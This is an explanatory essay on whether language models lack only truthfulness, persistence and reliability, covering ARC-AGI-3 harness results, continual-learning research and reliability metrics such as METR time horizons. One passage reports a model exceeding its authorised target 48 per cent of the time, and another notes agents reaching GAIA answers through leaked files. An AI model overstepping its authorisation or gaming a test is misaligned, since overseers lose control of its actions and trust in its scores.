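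A model's ability to recognize what it doesn't know doesn't simply grow with intelligence. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can just say so, while a model that knows some has to work out how far to trust itself. The less capable model may therefore be more truthful, because its ignorance is easier to recognize. Questions just beyond what a model knows reveal more about its truthfulness than questions about very obscure facts, and a test that mixes the two will hide how well the model recognizes the limits of its knowledge when it knows something about the subject.

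A model that abstained instead of guessing would make fewer errors, but it would also succeed at fewer things, because some of the occasional successes that count towards the breadth of today's models are lucky guesses. This complicates the claim that models lack only truthfulness, persistence and reliability, since gaining truthfulness in this way would reduce their breadth.

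## Persistence in effort, memory and goals

People who complain that language models give up or forget may be referring to any of three kinds of persistence. Persistence in effort means keeping at a task until it is finished, which takes enough working memory to keep track of it. Without it, a model may abandon a long task halfway or lose track of what it was doing. Lasting memory means carrying what one learned on one occasion over to the next. Without it, a model may begin each conversation with no trace of what it learned in the last one. Persistence of goals means continuing to want something of one's own accord and acting on it without instructions. Without it, a model may do nothing until somebody asks.

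A system can persist in effort, memory or goals without persisting in the other two. When the ARC Prize Foundation checks a new puzzle game, it runs a program that presses buttons at random for up to a million moves, to make sure that luck alone can't beat any level after the first. The program persists in effort, but it doesn't learn and has no goals. An email filter that updates itself whenever a user marks a message as spam has lasting memory, but it spends a fraction of a second on each message and has no goals of its own. A man with severe amnesia may spend thirty years wanting to see his brother, even though he can't follow a recipe to the end or remember his doctor's name.

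### A game without instructions

Researchers often measure effort by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle games, ARC-AGI-3, make it easier to see what effort depends on. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of them, 25 public and the rest private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or says what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and the designers tried to make each one different from the others and from existing games. Nothing changes until the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

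Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics introduced earlier. A player who forgets what she discovered on level two has to discover it again on level four. *VISTA* (2026), a study of one harness for these games, argues that AI agents likewise need to keep what they have inferred and apply it across levels. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's report on its previous competition, listed memory among the new abilities that the games would require.

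Rediscovery lowers an AI system's score because it takes extra moves. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of moves the system took, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap of 115 per cent. A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores nothing. Later levels count for more: in a five-level game, the last makes up a third of the total and the first a fifteenth. Only moves in the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

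The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two people finished each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation included only those that met this threshold. The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI later estimated from the published logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Still, the best model in the Foundation's table at the March 2026 release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on private games.

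### What each harness keeps between moves

On every turn, the harness sends the model text about the game, and the model replies with a move. Current models usually reason in private text before writing a visible reply. A model's memory of its own thinking therefore depends on which of these texts the harness sends back on the next turn.

The Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, sends a model's visible replies back to it but not its private reasoning. The model is told that its whole reply will reappear on the next turn, so it has to write down any idea it will need later. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the version that ARC Prize was using in July also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that leaves room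 for about 42 pictures of the grid, and a single level can take 50 moves.

The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning from one turn to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning.

Suppose a model works out in its private reasoning that a grey block opens a door only when pushed from below, and moves left to get around the block. On the next turn of the Standard harness, it can see that it moved left but not why, unless it made a note, so it may waste moves testing the block again. With the Provider Adapter, it can carry on with the plan.

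ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores in September 2026 at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

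The two best-known figures, 62.7 and 99.9, come from different rows. Within a row, the gain ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. The differences within the right-hand column are too small to be meaningful, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

In the left-hand column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Perhaps a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply instead, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort reasons briefly in private and then loses that reasoning. If that guess is right, preserved reasoning can't explain the 96.7 per cent in the bottom row, because there was none to preserve, and compaction probably explains most of it.

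### Whether the gain belongs to the model

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues from that bottom row. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW concludes that the 99.9 per cent score belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. It also warns against comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which comes from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent in the same harness.

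TNW is right that the harness caused the difference between the two columns. But the Provider Adapter preserves Astra's own thinking and contains no knowledge of the games, and preserving a weaker model's thinking achieves less. When OpenAI switched on the same two features for Sol, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, a large gain that still leaves Sol far below Astra. The comparison is rough because Astra's scores come from private games, and ARC Prize has at different times described the public set as easier and as harder than the private one.

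Other harnesses supply much more than memory. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses with a few public games in mind, then tried these on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0 both with and without the harness. Much of the intelligence behind the high score presumably came from the people who had worked out a strategy. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Astra's adapter is acceptable by this standard. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95 per cent in its harness, against 30.16 per cent officially, but this is harder to assess because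 it is a developer's own figure for its own product.

The Provider Adapter is also closer to how people took the test. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they kept their train of thought between moves. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. That harness tests a real skill, which is choosing what to write down. Astra is fairly good at it. In one game it invented a shorthand that recorded the lengths of several moving parts, where to click to control them and the order in which to change them. Models that score about the same with the adapter can differ greatly in this skill. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent with the adapter and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46.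 *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives their scores in the Standard harness as 81.2 and 49.8. If those figures are right, a gap of less than one point with the adapter grows to about 31 points when the models have to take their own notes.

There is good evidence that developers can fix the models' faults in working memory, since two settings tripled Sol's score with no change to the model. How well the score measures general intelligence is a separate question, and more effort isn't always an improvement. OpenAI's launch page describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its instructions. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, Sol kept going when it should have stopped, and went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time. Astra never did.

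### The Great Palm and the person with amnesia

Astra's notes last for one game, and neither harness changes Astra's parameters, so it starts each game as the same model. Some people think this lack of lasting memory is all that separates language models from general intelligence.

*Language models are nearly AGIs but we don't notice it*, an essay Philosophy Bear posted on LessWrong around the end of 2022, imagines a model called the Great Palm, with the fluency of OpenAI's GPT-3 and the question-answering ability of Google's PaLM-540B. The model has a short-term memory, which is the window of text it can take in at once, and a long-term memory fixed during training. Philosophy Bear argued that it lacked only continuous learning, the ability to keep adding the important parts of what it reads to its long-term memory. With that ability it would be an AGI, because it could make a reasonable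 attempt at nearly every task a person could do through a text console.

One objection is that the Great Palm can't see, hear or draw. Philosophy Bear answers that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, was plainly a general intelligence, and that a definition of AGI shouldn't exclude disabled people. Another objection is that the model would surely fail at some tasks, and the reply is that intelligent aliens would probably fail at some human tasks too. Philosophy Bear was not certain that continuous learning was the only gap, and asked readers for counterexamples. The essay's list of what the model lacks is shorter than the list of truthfulness, persistence and reliability, and it leaves out truthfulness.

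One reader replied that someone with amnesia probably remains generally intelligent, so continuous learning may not be necessary either. The reply uses the essay's own principle against it. If a definition that excludes deaf and blind people is wrong, one that excludes people with amnesia looks wrong for the same reason. If the reply is right, the Great Palm either was already an AGI or lacked something other than lasting memory.

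But an adult with amnesia had decades to learn before the injury, so the example concerns having intelligence rather than acquiring it. A child who kept nothing from one day to the next would never learn to talk. This difference alone doesn't refute the reply, because a language model has also learned a great deal before anyone uses it.

Amnesia also destroys less than the reply assumes. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while watching his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues reported on three young people whose amnesia dated from birth or childhood. They couldn't reliably recall the events of their day, yet they attended ordinary schools and learned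 to speak, read and remember facts about as well as low-average or average pupils. They did this without a lifetime of earlier learning to draw on, using a form of lasting memory that the injury had spared.

A model whose parameters never change in use is less like any of these people than like a woman whose brain stopped changing on her thirtieth birthday, so that she woke every morning exactly as she was that day. During the day she could give legal advice, follow a new argument or work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Most people would say she was still generally intelligent, but she could never learn Portuguese or a new job that takes two months to pick up.

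Whether she has general intelligence in the full sense depends on which tasks count. If it means doing well over a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones that take up to a day, she has it, and the reply to Philosophy Bear succeeds. ARC Prize instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and by that definition she falls well short. Philosophy Bear's own criterion, a reasonable attempt at nearly all text tasks, is closer to the first. Another commenter pointed out that a window of 50,000 tokens already held about as much as a person could type in a day, so better short-term memory was largely unnecessary. A long enough window can lengthen the frozen day, but the model still can't carry what it learned into the next one.

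### Learning that lasts

The simplest way to give a model lasting memory is to keep training it on new data as it arrives. This tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses things it learned earlier. The same parameters serve many purposes, and training on new facts adjusts them to reduce the model's error on those facts, regardless of the effect on its other knowledge and abilities.

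In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues measured how much a model forgets when it learns new facts. They taught a model new facts and then tested it on older general-knowledge questions. After ordinary training of all the parameters, its score on the old questions fell by 89 per cent. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on instead, it fell by 71 per cent. They then took a model with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots that responded strongly to the new facts but seldom to other text. This model learned the new facts about as well, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11 per cent.

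In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and train on them. A model trained on the passage itself later answered 33.5 per cent of questions about it correctly without seeing it again. A model trained on its own notes, after learning by reinforcement which notes worked best, answered 47 per cent correctly. But as the model learned more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used a model that could see a worked example to train a copy that couldn't. The copy learned several skills in a row without losing the earlier ones. These results are encouraging, but a few skills or a set of facts is very little compared with what an employee learns in a year.

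Other developers leave the model's parameters unchanged and put the memory in the harness. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that can save and edit memories and skills while it plays ARC-AGI-3, and run a saved skill later. A component called the Refiner runs after every lost game and completed level. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who Faisal says won first prize for a paper in the 2026 ARC Prize competition, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. Astra has built such tools for itself. When ARC Prize let it run code in a more elaborate harness, it played a maze game by writing separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict how the patrols moved, and check its predictions against the game.

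Memory of this sort is almost the reverse of Molaison's, who got better at drawing but couldn't remember the practice. A model with a good notebook can look up exactly what it did last week, but its parameters haven't changed, so it improves only as far as its notes and saved programs can help it. Notes and programs may provide most of what matters for programming or book-keeping. They are likely to help much less with skills that people find hard to put into words, such as recognizing a good design, and the model may need learning that changes its parameters.

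### The Oracle of Delphi

A model with excellent working memory and a lasting record of everything it had done might still sit idle until somebody typed a request. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* in 2026 that language models already have general intelligence, don't think a model has to start anything itself to count as intelligent. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when consulted. People normally have both intelligence and autonomy, but it doesn't follow that intelligence requires autonomy.

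Many people disagree. One commenter on the Great Palm essay calls agency the biggest missing piece, because deciding what to do or write about next isn't, even in theory, part of what a text predictor does. Another expects a general intelligence to want to shape the world to achieve some goal. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so an oracle doesn't meet that definition, however wise its answers are. *ARC-AGI-3* calls goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy" and lists it with exploration, modelling and planning as the four components of what it calls agentic intelligence.

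The games test goal-setting only in a limited sense. The instructions tell the model that its goal is to win, and the model has to work out what winning consists of. This takes inference, but so does a good employee's reading of a vague instruction. A model could score 100 per cent without ever setting a goal of its own.

Replying to the first commenter, another reader suggested connecting the model to something people interact with constantly. The model would then act continuously, the reader argued, and this would not differ in any important way from acting unprompted. Somebody objected that the Earth also responds constantly to what people do, and nobody calls it intelligent. The answer was that the Earth can't understand new concepts, apply them correctly and solve problems. That answer helps Chen and colleagues more than their critics, because it bases intelligence on understanding and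 problem-solving and treats constant activity as an extra.

In the 1980s, Dominique Laplane and colleagues described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, who might spend hours doing nothing without feeling bored. When prompted, they could do most of what they had done before, with little or no loss on tests of intellect. These cases suggest that a mind can keep its intelligence after losing most of its initiative. They don't show that a mind could have developed without goals, because these patients, like the adult with amnesia, had built up their abilities during an active life.

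The Oracle argument has a limit, though, because an oracle still needs persistence towards goals that other people give it, which is persistence in effort. To answer a question that takes a week of work, it must keep track of the question all week, set itself smaller goals and drop the ones that lead nowhere. It doesn't need a goal that it formed for itself and keeps when nobody is asking it anything.

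A visitor can ask an oracle which problems are worth working on. This matters because a critic could object that choosing worthwhile problems is a large part of intelligence, especially in science, and that an oracle leaves the choice to its visitors. If the oracle's suggestions are good, a few lines of code could supply the missing initiative by sending it the question every morning and instructing it to start work. If they are bad, the oracle lacks judgement, and goals of its own would only set it to work on the wrong problems. Mollick's model showed the same lack of judgement when it did not flag anything wrong with its joyless literature course.

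## What reliability means and how it is measured

People call a model unreliable when it does the same job well one day and badly the next, even if it is truthful, finishes whatever it starts and remembers all of it. They also use the word for a model that can't do a certain job at all, and for one whose failures surprise its users. Software engineers settled on a narrower meaning of reliability long before language models existed.

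### A probability with conditions attached

The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability that a program will run without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. A reliability figure is therefore meaningful only if someone has specified what counts as a failure, how long the program has to run and in what conditions.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, adapted this definition. A language model works only when somebody gives it something to do, so they replaced the length of time with a number of tasks, each of which may take several prompts. For the environment they used an operational profile, written π, which gives the probability of each task that users might bring. Reliability, *R*(*n*, π), is then the probability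 that the model succeeds at every one of the next *n* tasks drawn at random from that profile. If the probability of success on one such task is θ, and the tasks don't affect one another, then

*R*(*n*, π) = θⁿ

A model that succeeds at 95 per cent of tasks has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at ten in a row. An ordinary accuracy score estimates only *R*(1, π), and only for the mix of tasks that the test's makers chose.

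An assessor has to estimate θ from test results. Suppose a model passes all 100 tasks in a test, and the assessor began by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The textbook calculation then gives a probability of 101/(101 + *n*) that the model will also pass the next *n* tasks. That is 99 per cent for one more task and about 50 per cent for a hundred more. The result depends partly on the assessor's starting assumption, so HIP-LLM, a method proposed by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, uses a range of starting assumptions and reports upper and lower bounds.

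### The same model for two users

In a test of the method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. If nine-tenths of a user's tasks were like the first set and the rest were like the second, the model would succeed at 87 per cent of them and have a 26 per cent chance of ten successes in a row. With the opposite mix, it would succeed at 59 per cent, and the chance of ten successes in a row would fall to half a per cent.

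In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) concludes that reliability is a property of a model together with its users and their conditions. Zhao draws on a classic study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. By the same reasoning, a long list of odd questions that a language model answers wrongly is little evidence of how reliable it is for someone who never asks them.

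Benchmark makers often pick hard tasks to expose weaknesses, so the scores can rank models but don't estimate how often one will fail in ordinary use. Results can also vary greatly with the kind of task. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons mostly on software and research tasks. When its researchers applied the same method to visual computer use, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, which METR (2026) attributes to faults such as poor perception. Zhao also cites an experiment in which changing the prompt's format, but not its meaning, changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points.

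A meaningful claim about reliability therefore has to be quite long. In Zhao's example, a company wants to use a customer-support model to handle billing disputes. It will accept a particular version of the model, for a described population of customers, only if it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2.5 per cent of conversations contain a serious failure, such as wrong billing advice. If the conversations were independent, 119 test conversations without a serious failure would be enough. A limit of 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000. Conversations about the same incident or with the same customer aren't independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

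The company must also decide whether passing a customer on to a human counts as a failure. The same question arises when a model answers "I don't know", so training a model to abstain may make it more truthful but less reliable for users who count abstentions as failures.

### Twelve measures

A success rate, even on carefully specified tasks, doesn't show how a model fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws four dimensions of reliability from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge their systems. A consistent system behaves the same way each time in the same conditions, and a robust one keeps performing well when conditions change. A predictable system recognises when it is likely to fail. A safe system, in the paper's narrow sense, does limited harm when it fails. The paper turns these dimensions into twelve measures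 for AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Measure | How they calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each kind of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| Consistency | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
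| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools break, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | The same, with changed data formats or tool names |
| Robustness | Wording | The same, with paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often the agent is more confident of a success than of a failure, over all such pairs |
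| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Safety is reported separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

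An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1 for outcome consistency. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04, but an agent that fails all five times also scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues intended this because they wanted to measure reliability separately from ability. Their measure therefore differs from the engineers', which gives a system that always fails a reliability of zero. Their measure is useful too, since a business can plan around an agent that always fails at refunds by having somebody else give them. But a person who says that models lack only reliability means the engineers' kind, because steady failure would not make a model generally intelligent.

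Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also paraphrased the instructions, made some tools fail, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

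### What improved and what didn't

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the same researchers post their results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. GPT-6 Astra isn't among the 15 models evaluated.

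The tracker's leaderboard makes it possible to see which parts of the score moved:

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

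Robustness could hardly rise, because even the least accurate agent scored 0.92. A third of the overall score was therefore close to its ceiling from the start, which makes overall progress look slower. Consistency had room to improve but gained little. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order.

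Predictability seems to have improved a great deal, but part of the gain follows automatically from accuracy. An agent that always claimed complete certainty would get a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent scored 0.81 with an accuracy of 80 per cent, and would have scored 0.84 by reporting 80 per cent confidence every time. Its discrimination was 0.54, where chance would give 0.5, so its confidence barely distinguished its failures from its successes. This agent almost entirely lacked the ability to judge its own answers, which would make a gain in truthfulness good evidence of intelligence. The most reliable agent was considerably better at it.

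The main finding is therefore sound for consistency and for some agents' discrimination, but weaker for the overall score, which has no common unit with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also used only two benchmarks, a narrow sample of what agents do, and a single harness for each. Their published results fix two earlier problems. An early version of the formula gave a task zero for consistency unless all five runs agreed, and some agents had been able to reach the answers to GAIA, either in a file that the harness left accessible or on websites that host copies of the test.

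In tests of robustness, most agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request. A person who understood the task would probably have more trouble with a broken tool than with new wording. Sensitivity to wording may therefore be a sign of incomplete understanding, even though it is scored as unreliability.

### Long tasks and half-lives

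Small differences in reliability at each step lead to very large differences in the probability of finishing a task with many steps. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the task, then the probability of finishing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. This is the HIP-LLM formula with steps in place of tasks.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
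|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent can turn it from one that usually fails a 100-step task into one that usually succeeds, though the gain would look trivial on a test of single steps. A model may therefore become able to do much longer tasks without gaining any new kind of ability, which is roughly what people who think only reliability is missing expect.

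METR's time horizons are the best-known data on long tasks. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They paid skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each one took. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to show how the agents' success rate fell as the tasks took people longer. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its predicted success rate is 50 per cent. It measures task difficulty rather than the agent's own working time, which is usually much shorter.

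Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, an essay of May 2025, suggested a simple explanation for these curves. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and the 50 per cent horizon, *h*, is its half-life. The probability of completing a task of length *t* is

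*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Under this model, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing two days' work. The horizon at any success rate *q* is *h* × ln *q* / ln 0.5, where *h* is the half-life, the length of task the agent finishes half the time. The horizon is about a third of the half-life at 80 per cent success, a seventh at 90 per cent and a seventieth at 99 per cent. Each further nine in the success rate, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, divides the horizon by about ten.

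When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. The half-life model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the measurements. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents seldom recover from their errors.

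### Where the half-life model fails

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fits a constant chance of failure much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of nearly 11. A constant chance of failure implies a ratio of about 3. With a half-life of 289 minutes, the model should have had an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes. It should also have succeeded at 94 per cent of 27-minute tasks rather than 80 per cent, so it failed at short tasks more often than its results on long ones would predict.

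Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which allows the chance of failure to change as a task goes on:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the timescale. If *k* is 1, the chance of failure per minute is constant, as Ord had assumed. If *k* is below 1, that chance falls over time, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. He reads the values for AI agents as clustering around 0.6. On a Weibull curve, the 50 per cent horizon is 3.1^(1/*k*) times the 80 per cent horizon, or 6.6 times when *k* is 0.6.

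That is closer to Opus 4.5's ratio, but still well short of it. A ratio of 10.7 would require a *k* of about 0.48. Yet when Hamilton added Opus 4.5 to the analysis, its estimated *k* was similar to those of other agents, which Ord found puzzling. The discrepancy may be partly noise, because there is little data for any single model. METR (2026) has since pointed out that its estimates of how long tasks take people are imprecise. This tends to lower the 80 per cent horizons and raise the strongest models' 50 per cent horizons, which would inflate the ratio between them. METR's very tentative corrections, a 30 per cent cut in the 50 per cent horizon and a 20 per cent rise in the 80 per cent one, would reduce Opus 4.5's ratio from 10.7 to about 6.

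Even a real decline in the chance of failure doesn't prove that agents become steadier as they work. Ord had noted in his first essay that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 24 hours on the other half. Its chance of failing per minute never changes within a task, but over the whole set its 80 per cent horizon would be about 7 minutes and its 50 per cent horizon about 53, a ratio above 7. This happens because most of its successes on longer tasks come from the kind it is good at.

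Data on GPT-5 suggest that tasks differ in this way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, about two-thirds of its failures in this range came on tasks it never completed.

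This is awkward for the claim that models lack only reliability. GPT-5 was more like a worker who can do some jobs and not others than one who can do them all but has good and bad days, even though a 50 per cent success rate suggests the latter. METR normally runs each task six times, so GPT-5 may have been able to do a few of the tasks it seemed unable to do, but only rarely. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of success on a task will fail all six runs about half the time. But failures that frequent are hard to describe as occasional lapses.

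### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the difference between the two kinds of failure directly. They divided a model's error into a systematic and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour varies around that average. If a model answers B to a question every time and the right answer is C, its error is all bias. If its answers vary among A, B, C and D, much of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when a model makes the same errors every time, to 1, when its errors follow no pattern. A model can make fewer errors than another and still have a higher error-incoherence.

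Hägele and colleagues sampled at least 30 responses to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error was random. Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared different responses to the same question. The longer responses were again more random, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

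Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors were more systematic than those of smaller models on easy questions and tended to be more random on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share of errors, and so did combining several answers.

These findings offer some support for the claim about reliability, because a model whose wrong answers vary will often produce the right one too. They seem to conflict with METR's data on GPT-5, in which most failures were probably systematic, but the two measure different things. Hägele and colleagues gave models partial credit, for example by counting how many tests their code passed. If an agent passed different tests on each attempt but never all of them, its error would be largely random, yet METR would record that it always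 failed the task. Hägele and colleagues also tested models from 2025, so the proportions of random and systematic error may have changed since.

Random errors can show that a model has an ability but uses it inconsistently. They can also come from a lack of ability, like the errors of someone who throws darts with his eyes closed. The model's success rate on each task must be well above chance before scattered results count as evidence of an ability that it uses inconsistently.

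### Errors that spread and errors that get repaired

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that steps are independent and that any error makes the whole task fail. Real work rarely fits either assumption. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that start in a fresh session and say that agents with memory and tools need a different model, because what happens in one task affects the next.

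An early error can cause later ones. If an agent misreads a figure in step 3, every sum that uses the figure will be wrong. Seeing its own errors can also lead a model to make more of them, because a harness feeds the model's earlier output back to it. To test this, Akshit Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025). The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

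An agent can also become more reliable by correcting its errors. Suppose it makes an error in 1 per cent of its steps, but fixes nine out of ten errors before they do any damage. Only 0.1 per cent of steps then go wrong for good, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

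Hamilton found that *k* did not improve as models grew. Newer models failed less often throughout a task, but their chance of failure didn't fall any faster as the task went on. For people doing the same tasks, *k* was about 0.37, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. This suggested to Hamilton that people are better at correcting their errors. Ord had noticed something similar in 2025. People had about a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of an hour and a half. If their chance of failure were constant, they would succeed 6 per cent of the time at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time.

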